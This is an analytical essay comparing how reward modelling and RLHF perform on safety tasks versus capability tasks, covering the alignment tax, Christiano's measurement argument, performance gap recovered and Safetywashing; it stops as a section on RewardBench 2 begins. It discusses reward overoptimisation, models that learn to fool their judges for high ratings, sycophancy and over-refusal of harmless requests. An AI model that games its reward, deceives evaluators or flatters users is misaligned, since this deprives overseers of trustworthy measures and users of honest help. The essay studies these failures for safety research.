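# How alignment techniques such as reward modelling perform on safety-relevant tasks compared with capability tasks

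## Reward modelling and the worry that safety tasks will lag

Reward modelling is a method for training an AI system on tasks for which nobody can write down an exact measure of success. People judge samples of the system's work, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains to produce work that the reward model scores highly. When the system is a language model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

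Reward modelling is an alignment technique, a method for making AI systems act as people intend. Developers use it on both capability tasks and safety-relevant tasks. Capability tasks measure general skill or useful output, as in mathematics, coding or paid work. Safety-relevant tasks are those where failure means harm, deception or a loss of human oversight, such as refusing to help with a weapon or admitting a mistake. They also include research meant to make AI safer. A long-standing worry is that reward modelling and similar techniques will work better on capability tasks, so that systems become useful faster than they become safe. One reason for the worry is economic, since developers have little reason to adopt a safety method that makes their product worse. Another is technical, since training needs a score and some goals are much easier to score than others.

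### From comparisons to a trained system

Unlike an Atari game, answering email or running a business doesn't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning one from the user. A reward model learns what the user wants, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, finds a way to achieve it.

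*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the models' answers, four to nine at a time, and the researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36.

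The next step turns comparisons into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

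where $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

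*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry is a modelling assumption. It is a fairly strong one, because it supposes that a single number captures everything people like about an answer. It cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, which is why the InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. So a high score means that people would probably prefer this answer to the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of them is safe. The human judgements are also noisy. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

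Finally the language model trains against the reward model. It writes an answer, receives a score, and shifts towards answers that score better. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart in the answers they tend to give, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen human judgements on only one range of answers. Far outside that range its scores are guesses, and a system under pressure to raise its score will find the guesses that err upwards. Overoptimisation is the result of pushing too hard: the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the work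 falls. Leike and colleagues reproduced an early case from Atari, in which an agent's score according to a frozen reward model climbed as its score in the game collapsed.

Developers can train models on some tasks without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The drift penalty can stay the same. The model receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that the check compares the result with a known answer in mathematics and runs the code against a suite of tests in programming.

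Current language models go through both kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work done after a model's initial training on text into three parts: teaching it to follow instructions, tuning it to human preferences, and training it on verifiable rewards. Lambert associates the preference stage mostly with style and tastes that are hard to quantify, along with a smaller gain in capability. He associates the verifiable stage with better performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. An early and popular use of RLHF was for safety, to make models both helpful and harmless.

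The quality of the reward signal depends on whether people can easily and reliably tell a good result from a bad one. Capability tasks often get an exact signal and safety tasks an approximate one, but both include tasks that are hard to check. A simple test can confirm that an agent left a forbidden file alone, which is a safety matter, while no test can confirm that a novel is good, which is a matter of capability.

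### The demand that alignment should cost nothing

Leike and colleagues set three requirements for a solution to the alignment problem. It should keep working as systems grow more capable, it should be good enough in practice without being perfect, and it should be economical. By the third requirement, an aligned agent should cost no more to train and perform no worse than agents trained in other ways. They reasoned that if aligned agents cost more or did less, somebody would build unaligned ones instead. Later writers call a technique "competitive" if it meets this requirement.

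They held rival proposals to the same standard. They thought imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term, because a system that imitates people can at best match them. Another proposal was to build short-sighted agents that maximise only their immediate reward. Such agents might be safer, since many bad plans take several steps to succeed, but the user has to work out which individual actions lead to a good outcome, and this reduces performance.

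Leike and colleagues thought reward modelling did better on this score because the user only has to judge outcomes. A person can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it, and does not have to comment on every step of the agent's training. Developers can also switch to a stronger learning algorithm when one becomes available. These benefits depend on the paper's stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, although checking usually becomes easier than answering if an explanation is also required.

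They saw no reason in principle for safety to lag. They listed classic safety failures, including agents that resist their off switch, cause irreversible side effects, or cheat when their supervisor is away. They hoped reward modelling would deal with all of these, because people do not want them and a good enough reward model would learn that along with everything else. They also thought alignment might get easier with capability, if a system that is effective in the real world has already had to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation. But they described this as a research direction and said nobody could guarantee its success.

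Two of the difficulties they described affect safety tasks more than most others. One is that some mistakes must not happen even once. A personal assistant should never send certain emails, and a cooking robot should never use a poisonous ingredient. A system learning to play a game can lose ten thousand times without harm, but in these cases the reward model has to be right about situations the agent has never visited, where a learned model is least reliable.

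The other difficulty is that people cannot judge some outcomes without help, such as machine code, the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, or the internal activations of a neural network. The last example matters for safety research because examining a network's internals is one way to find out whether it can be trusted. Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. For instance, before training an agent to write research papers, one would train another to check that the experiments are sound and accurately reported. They left open whether small errors by the helper agents would grow into large ones as the tasks got harder.

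Reward modelling also worked unevenly in early experiments. In nine Atari games, researchers compared the rewards that a model had learned from people's preferences with the real game scores. The two matched well in some games, such as *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*, and poorly in others, such as *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Since the same method and kind of feedback gave such different results in games unrelated to safety, a difference in performance between a safety task and a capability task may also have little to do with safety.

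### Christiano's argument about goals that are easy to measure

The best-known reason to expect a lag comes from the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and do more of what works. But if they want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error is no use, because no quick result shows whether an attempt succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it would help.

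Christiano's examples include reducing reported crimes, which is easier to measure than actually preventing crime, and raising people's stated satisfaction with life, which is easier to measure than helping them live well. Easily measured goals already have an advantage in human institutions, and Christiano claims that machine learning "will widen the gap" because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies as long as their results can be measured.

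Problems arise when people use powerful trial-and-error search to optimise proxies for what they care about. A police force that optimises for few complaints and a strong sense of public security will at first reduce crime. As the search becomes more powerful, it finds easier ways to improve the same measures, such as hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People can notice this and fix the measures for a while. Christiano expected these fixes to become too complex for unaided human judgement, so that making them would also depend on trial and error against some measurable target.

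Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, restated the argument as a chain of claims: machine learning is better at easily measured goals than at hard-to-measure ones, society will deploy systems that pursue measurable proxies, those systems will gain influence, and by the time the proxies diverge from the real goals, people will be unable to take that influence back. The first claim holds only if nobody has found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Christiano thought that techniques for hard-to-measure goals would most likely succeed, and he wrote *What failure looks like* to describe what follows if they do not. But in later discussion, he put the chance of training a system that generalises in the intended way, given a real effort, at no less than 25% to 50% when arguing with pessimists and no more than 50% to 75% when arguing with optimists.

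Clarke's example of the mechanism was predictive policing in the United States. Fairness is harder to specify than crime rates, and a department with a tight budget has reason to keep using a cheap algorithm that is biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that the example supported Clarke's argument. The alternative to a biased algorithm may be biased officers, higher costs and more crime, and it is not obvious which option people would choose on reflection. Clarke accepted the point but added that a bad algorithm might become entrenched. An AI system that does poorly on a hard-to-measure goal may therefore still do better than whatever it replaced.

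The InstructGPT project illustrates the measurement problem more directly, because its researchers ran into it with safety in particular. They wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. For helpfulness, they could ask which answer people preferred. For honesty, they couldn't compare the model's statements with what it "believed", because they had no access to any such belief. They measured whether the statements were true instead, and acknowledged that this captured only a small part of honesty. For harm, they first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained sexual or violent content. In this influential project, the safety goals had to be measured more indirectly than helpfulness, though that doesn't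 show that the safety training worked badly.

Christiano's argument is about measurement and bears on safety only indirectly. Taken literally, it implies that a chatbot should be easy to train to refuse plainly dangerous requests, because a judge can recognise such refusals at a glance, and hard to train in long-range business strategy. It implies a lag on safety tasks only to the extent that they are harder to check than the capability tasks they are compared with.

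### Would people notice?

A critic writing at the end of the 2010s raised three objections to Christiano's scenario. The first was that people apply every new tool too widely, see it fail, and then learn where it is useful. The critic's historical example was George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, in the late 1940s and tried it on his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he relied on common sense instead.

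Defenders of the scenario answered that Dantzig's computer only made suggestions, which he could ignore. People have less chance to catch errors when a system acts by itself and its mistakes are subtler. The defenders also argued that the scenario has no historical precedent, because it assumes AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it. The first answer seems better to me, but it is incomplete. The vinegar suggestion was easy to recognize as a mistake, whereas Christiano worries about failures that the measurement itself hides, like crimes that never enter the statistics. The history of visible blunders is weak evidence about those failures.

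The second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use, yet the critic saw no particular sign of measurable goals crowding out goals that are harder to measure. The reply was partly that AI still played a very small role in the economy, and partly that signs did exist, in biased classifiers and in social media feeds tuned for clicks. If the evidence was missing only because AI's role was small, it should appear as AI spreads, so observing deployed systems could refute the prediction.

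The third objection was that there is no clear reason to single out ease of measurement as the dividing line. Machine learning also does better where data are plentiful. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but the record holds a few hundred data points at best, far too few to train a large network. Machine learning also handled cause and effect poorly, so one could tell an equally alarming story about goals that depend on understanding causes. Shah replied that he expected further progress to remove the other weaknesses, and that the difficulty of getting systems to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to persist. One could reasonably doubt that forecast. The objection also matters for interpreting results, because when a system does worse on a safety task than on a capability task, a shortage of safety data may explain the gap just as well as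 difficulty of measurement.

### Following instructions or earning high ratings

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, criticised a different step. He first read the essay as a warning about narrow systems, each built around a single metric, and doubted that such a system could organise a cover-up of crime figures. He thought this would take reasoning about as general as a person's, and that a system capable of it could presumably learn a vague goal from a few examples or a sentence of instruction. Christiano replied that he had not meant to restrict the argument to narrow systems, and Ngo partly withdrew the criticism.

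The remaining disagreement was about generalisation, or how training on one set of tasks shapes behaviour on others. Nobody can train a system on thousands of ten-year programmes to reduce crime. Ngo expected developers to train on a wide variety of shorter tasks, each with a plain-language instruction, and to rely on the habit of following instructions carrying over to longer tasks. InstructGPT's training roughly follows this pattern. Ngo argued that a general habit of following instructions contains no bias towards measurable goals, so a system told to prevent crime would have no particular reason to target crime statistics instead.

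Christiano answered that training might teach a model a slightly different habit from following the person's intention, which is doing whatever that person would rate highly. The two habits produce the same behaviour in most training examples, but where a model could fool its judge, aiming for a high rating earns more reward. Ngo replied that a model early in its training is not good at fooling anyone. It also sees the instruction in every example but need never see the reward, so it would more naturally learn to follow the person's intention first. Christiano thought that models were already responding to quirks of the people who label their answers.

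Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed to have settled the matter, and a simple experiment would not settle it, because a system that follows instructions and one that seeks high ratings would both receive high ratings. But their views predict different results on tasks where a judge is easy to mislead, which would include honesty about difficult questions and the quality of safety research. If Christiano is right, performance should fall off most on these tasks, whereas if Ngo is right, good behaviour on easily judged tasks should carry over to them.

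### Feedback for training and feedback for deployment

Ngo's distinction between training feedback and deployment feedback explained part of the disagreement. Training feedback has to be cheap because training needs so much of it. People use deployment feedback to judge whether a finished system is doing a good job and whether to keep using it. They need far less of it, so they can spend more on each judgement and wait longer for the result. One estimate in the discussion was that deployment feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per judgement. For crime, monthly complaint figures might be used for training, and an independent survey of victims several years later might be used to judge the outcome.

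Ngo found this reassuring because many goals that are too expensive to train on can still be measured well enough to expose a bad system. A system that has never trained on the victim survey has had no practice in gaming it, and he expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems. People would select the systems that did well in such studies, but each round of selection takes years, so he considered this a very weak pressure compared with training.

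Christiano expected a smaller gap. He thought it was realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, which would allow training on year-long outcomes. If training can already cover everything from one second to one month, a span of about six orders of magnitude, then two years is only a little over one order further. Developers also want their systems to do well after release and will design the training accordingly. More fundamentally, he argued that short-term and long-term feedback are both human judgements, made after different waits, whereas what people really want is something else and hard even to define. A system could generalise perfectly from weekly judgements to yearly ones and still pursue favourable judgements for their own sake.

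The size of the gap between training and deployment feedback determines how far a good result can be trusted. If deployment feedback is well separated from training, a pass is real evidence of quality because the system was never trained for that test. Once developers train on the same measure, or on a model that predicts it, a rising score may only show that the system has learned to score well. But a wide gap also means that the easily obtained signal used in training is a crude substitute for the judgement that counts.

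When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the same check can be used in training and evaluation, and it comes close to measuring the real goal. For safety, the criteria can differ between the two stages, as they did for InstructGPT. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were the researchers' real priorities. If a model trained this way falls short on harmlessness, the fault may lie with the instructions to the contractors, so the result is weak evidence of how well reward modelling can teach a system to be safe.

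## How performance is compared across task types

If a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and solves 70% of the problems in a mathematics test, that doesn't necessarily mean its training worked better for safety than for mathematics. The requests may have been obviously harmful and the problems hard. The chatbot may also have refused 94% of the requests before anyone trained it to. And a program that refuses everything would score 100% on the requests without any skill.

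Safety tests often give good scores to models with little skill. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on it and counted a model as safer the less of each task it completed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best. In R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B came last at recognising harmless behaviour there, judging only 4% of the harmless records correctly. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails at every step can do as well on AgentHarm as one that refuses, so a good score may reflect incompetence.

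Four measures each deal with part of this problem: accuracy corrected for chance, the alignment tax, performance gap recovered, and correlation with general capability.

### Accuracy corrected for chance

A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and a blind guess gets a quarter of questions with four options. If $a$ is a model's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the corrected score is

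$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect model. The formula comes from a simple picture of test-taking. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, then $a = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the corrected score. Take a model that scores 80% on a safety test with two options and 70% on a mathematics test with four. The safety score becomes $(0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 60\%$ and the mathematics score becomes $(0.7 - 0.25)/0.75 = 60\%$. The ten-point lead was entirely due to easier guessing.

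The guessing level depends on the metric and isn't always one divided by the number of options. R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right and the share of unsafe records that it catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In R-Judge $\pi$ is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues point out that this beats five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and on harmless ones, and the program scores only 0.5 on it.

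When an agent acts instead of picking from a list, researchers have to measure the chance score by experiment. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) describes such a measurement for agents that play procedurally generated video games. On new levels, one trained agent scored 5.1 times as much as random play, but it scored less than random play when it always took its highest-ranked action. Whether the agent beats chance therefore depends on how it chooses its actions, a detail that is missing from many published results.

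Chance correction also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is not true when the answer key consists of human judgements. The contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and the contractors erred independently, each of them was right about 84% of the time, and even a flawless reward model would match a contractor's choices only about 84% of the time. A mathematics test with a reliable answer key does not have this limit.

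The correction also does not account for difficulty, so a corrected score of 60% may come from an easy test or a very hard one. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test's useful range. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the leading models. A technique could appear to do nothing for a task only because scores on the test were already too high to show an improvement.

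### Alignment tax

The alignment tax compares a model with a version of itself that has had no safety training, so it avoids having to equate two different tests. If $Z_0$ is the baseline's score on a capability task and $Z_1$ is the safer model's score on the same task, then

$$\text{tax} = Z_0 - Z_1$$

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 proposal for reward modelling, calls the performance a model loses through alignment a performance tax. If a model's score falls from 80% to 76% after alignment, the tax is four points, and if it rises to 82%, the tax is minus two. Leike separates this from the money and effort that alignment takes and from the delay it causes before release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn nearly the same distinctions, between performance, cost and date.

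Leike's baseline is the unaligned model. A fairer baseline would be trained with the same amount of computing power (compute) as the aligned model. Safety training is usually added to ordinary training, so the safer model has also had more training. If it improves at mathematics, the extra training may be the cause, and comparing it with a baseline that stopped training earlier would hide a real alignment tax.

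Leike prefers to express the alignment tax as extra compute at inference time. A weaker model can often catch up by writing several answers and keeping the best, which takes more compute. If a fraction $f$ of tasks needs $n$ answers instead of one, the tax is $f(n-1)$, so writing two answers for every task is a tax of 100%. Leike put the tax for writing four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%, but a reader's note in *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrects this to 30%, because the first answer isn't extra.

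Buyers can compare a tax stated in this form with a price. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch. He was much less worried about a tax on systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If the research needed for a new model would cost 1% of its development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

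An alignment tax measures how much capability a model loses through safety training, but not how much safer it becomes. Safety training that changes nothing has a tax of zero. The measured tax also depends on which capabilities are tested, and Leike noted that standard benchmarks overlook how usable a model is. A raw language model may know a great deal but be awkward to work with, in which case alignment training makes it more useful without raising its benchmark scores. A model that refuses legitimate requests, however, is less useful in a way that a biology exam won't detect. Comparing how well a technique works for safety and for capability therefore requires measuring the gain on safety tasks alongside the tax.

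### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how well a strong model can learn from a supervisor that is worse than it at the task. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those imperfect labels. As a comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers and called its score the ceiling. The measure is

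$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score of the weakly trained strong model} - \text{score of the weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{score of the weak supervisor}}$$

Zero means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the poor labels did no harm. If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained model scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the model has recovered half of the gap. If the ceiling is 70%, it has recovered all of it. The measure is useful for comparing task types because it is relative to what the model could have achieved on each task with good supervision. A difficult task lowers the ceiling as well as the score. Burns and colleagues used the measure on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, and recovered much more of the gap on the language benchmarks than on reward modelling.

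The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a random change of half a point in the trained model's score moves the result by 25 percentage points. The measure also does not reflect the size of the gap, since recovering half of a two-point gap gives the same result as recovering half of a thirty-point gap.

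The ceiling comes from a single training run with one set of labels, so a model can exceed it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares several ways of training reward models on weak labels. With the best method, ANCHOR, the reward models scored on average 0.11 points above the ceiling on the kind of data they had trained on. On new kinds of data, they scored 5.45 points below models trained directly on correct labels for that data. High recovery on familiar kinds of data therefore doesn't guarantee high recovery on new ones.

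*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no ceiling. Researchers train the strong model on whatever small set of correct labels they have, then divide its error by the error of the strong model trained on weak labels. A ratio above 1 means that many weak labels led to a lower error than a few correct ones. Researchers often have to choose between the two in practice, but the ratio depends on how many correct labels they happened to have, which makes it hard to compare across tasks.

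Calculating performance gap recovered requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling model cannot be trained for tasks that people cannot evaluate, so they used tasks with known answers and hid those answers from the large model during training.

### Correlation with general capability

A safety score may rise only because models are getting smarter. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They used 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to Mixtral 8x22B, and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread, so that no test would dominate because of its units. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted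 combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, this is

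$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
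|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
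| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. On those benchmarks, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress in safety, the practice that gave the paper its title. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is unsurprising, because models score lower on it when they know more. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because more capable models flattered their users more.

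Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. Seemingly small choices about scoring can decide the matter. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A popular measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, whereas a measure called root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it splits into two parts:

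$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - q)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is how often the model is right when it states that confidence. Only the first part concerns honesty about uncertainty. A model that is right 95% of the time and claims 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. One that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% scores 0.24, about five times worse, although its confidence is just as accurate.

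### Objections and later tests

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented these results on the forum LessWrong, where readers questioned the method. One asked why the paper concentrated on correlation when what matters is how much a safety score rises with capability. If models' scores on a test run from 50.1% to 50.9% in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1 and the improvement is trivial. Adamk largely agreed, adding that a targeted safety technique would then stand out clearly against the small effect of scale.

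Another reader raised the more serious objection that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so a correlation between capability and safety could come from the safety work. A researcher could also change the result by choosing different models. Adamk accepted that the correlations do not show cause and might not last, and suggested calculating them within a group of models trained by the same methods. I think this sharply limits what one can conclude from *Safetywashing*. The paper shows which tests fail to separate safety from capability, but not how well reward modelling performs on either, because it never compares the same model with and without that training.

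*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. It did not rebuild the single capability score, so it is a related test rather than an exact replication. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. An example from BBQ, a common test of bias, shows how this can happen. The model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias.

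Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. If a study reports only how often models refuse harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets the top score. Desai and colleagues also found that the similarity between two benchmarks depended more on format than on subject. In their regression, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests graded by a language model. An apparent difference between performance on safety and mathematics could therefore result from comparing free-text tests with multiple-choice ones.

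Wang and colleagues show how unstable these correlations can be. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Correlations also depended on which R-Judge score was used. Results on the knowledge test MMLU had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with the ability to recognise harmless records.

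### Proxies for economic output and engagement

Most capability benchmarks are exams, which differ from the work people pay for. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, is more realistic because it takes its tasks from paid occupations. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, so the results depend on human judgement. Coding benchmarks are easier to score, but code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain or fail in cases the tests don't cover.

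Knowledge tests are at best a partial substitute for testing models on tasks that take several turns of conversation. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into one score and found that it had a correlation of 0.60 with success at multi-turn retail tasks across 20 models.

Sales measure what customers pay for, but they also depend on price, marketing and competitors. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

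Ratings and time spent are the usual proxies for engagement. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models from these votes using the Elo system from chess. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between these rankings and capability, so voters reward ability, but other things that please them may also affect the rankings. Time spent is harder to interpret, because a user may stay for an hour either because they enjoy the conversation or because it took that long to get a usable answer. Neither proxy measures whether users still think the conversation was worthwhile a week later.

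Sales and time spent have no score expected from random guessing and no natural maximum, so neither chance correction nor performance gap recovered applies to them. The best available comparison is usually a controlled experiment in which only some users get the changed system. Researchers can then compare the change in either proxy with the change in a safety measure for the same users. They still can't conclude that a 2% rise in sales is as large an achievement as a 2% fall in harmful answers.

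### Hard to check or safety-relevant?

The main confound, which would remain even if all the scores were comparable, is that many important safety tasks are also hard to check. A poor result could be due to either the task's safety relevance or the difficulty of checking it. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or whether it does what the user asked, and the second is an ordinary matter of capability.

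| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-relevant task** | Ignoring malicious instructions planted in a web page, which a fixed rule can detect | Judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run |
| **Capability task** | Solving a mathematics problem with a known answer | Writing a ten-year business strategy |

Suppose a technique recovers 80% of the performance gap on mathematics, a capability task that is easy to check, and 48% on judging code safety, a safety task that is hard to check. If it also recovers 50% on business strategy, which is hard to check, and 78% on resisting planted instructions, which is easy to check, then difficulty of checking explains nearly all of the shortfall. If it instead recovers 78% on business strategy and 50% on resisting planted instructions, the shortfall comes from the tasks being safety-relevant. If it recovers 78% on both,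 it falls short only when a task is both safety-relevant and hard to check. Christiano's argument about measurable goals implies the first pattern. A study that covers only mathematics and code safety cannot distinguish the three patterns, and adding only one of the other tasks can still leave two of them possible.

Existing tests fill the table unevenly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Fixed scoring rules are used in 28 of them, which puts much of the evidence in the easy column, and 24 measure safety without also scoring the same agent's useful work. The hard column is expensive to fill because somebody must eventually establish the right answer. Researchers can use a small amount of the costly deployment feedback that Ngo described, or they can train on poor labels for a task with known answers, as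 Burns and colleagues did. The second method imitates the difficulty of checking but may not reproduce the mistakes people make on a task they cannot judge.

The four tasks should also match in format and amount of training data. Otherwise, a difference in scores between mathematics and safety questions might arise because one set is multiple-choice and the other free-text, or because one has a million training examples and the other a thousand, rather than because the task types differ.

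## Reward model benchmarks: safety, mathematics, facts and agents

Researchers can test a reward model without using it to train anything. They give it a prompt with several answers, one of which they know to be the best, and count how often it scores that answer highest. By repeating this on several types of task, they can compare a single reward model's accuracy on safety with its accuracy on mathematics. Differences in training between models cannot explain a gap between these results, but easier questions or more training data on one subject still can.

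*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. It pairs each prompt with one better and one worse answer. Reward models soon scored close to 100% on parts of it. Leading models score about 20 points lower on its harder successor.

### Building RewardBench 2

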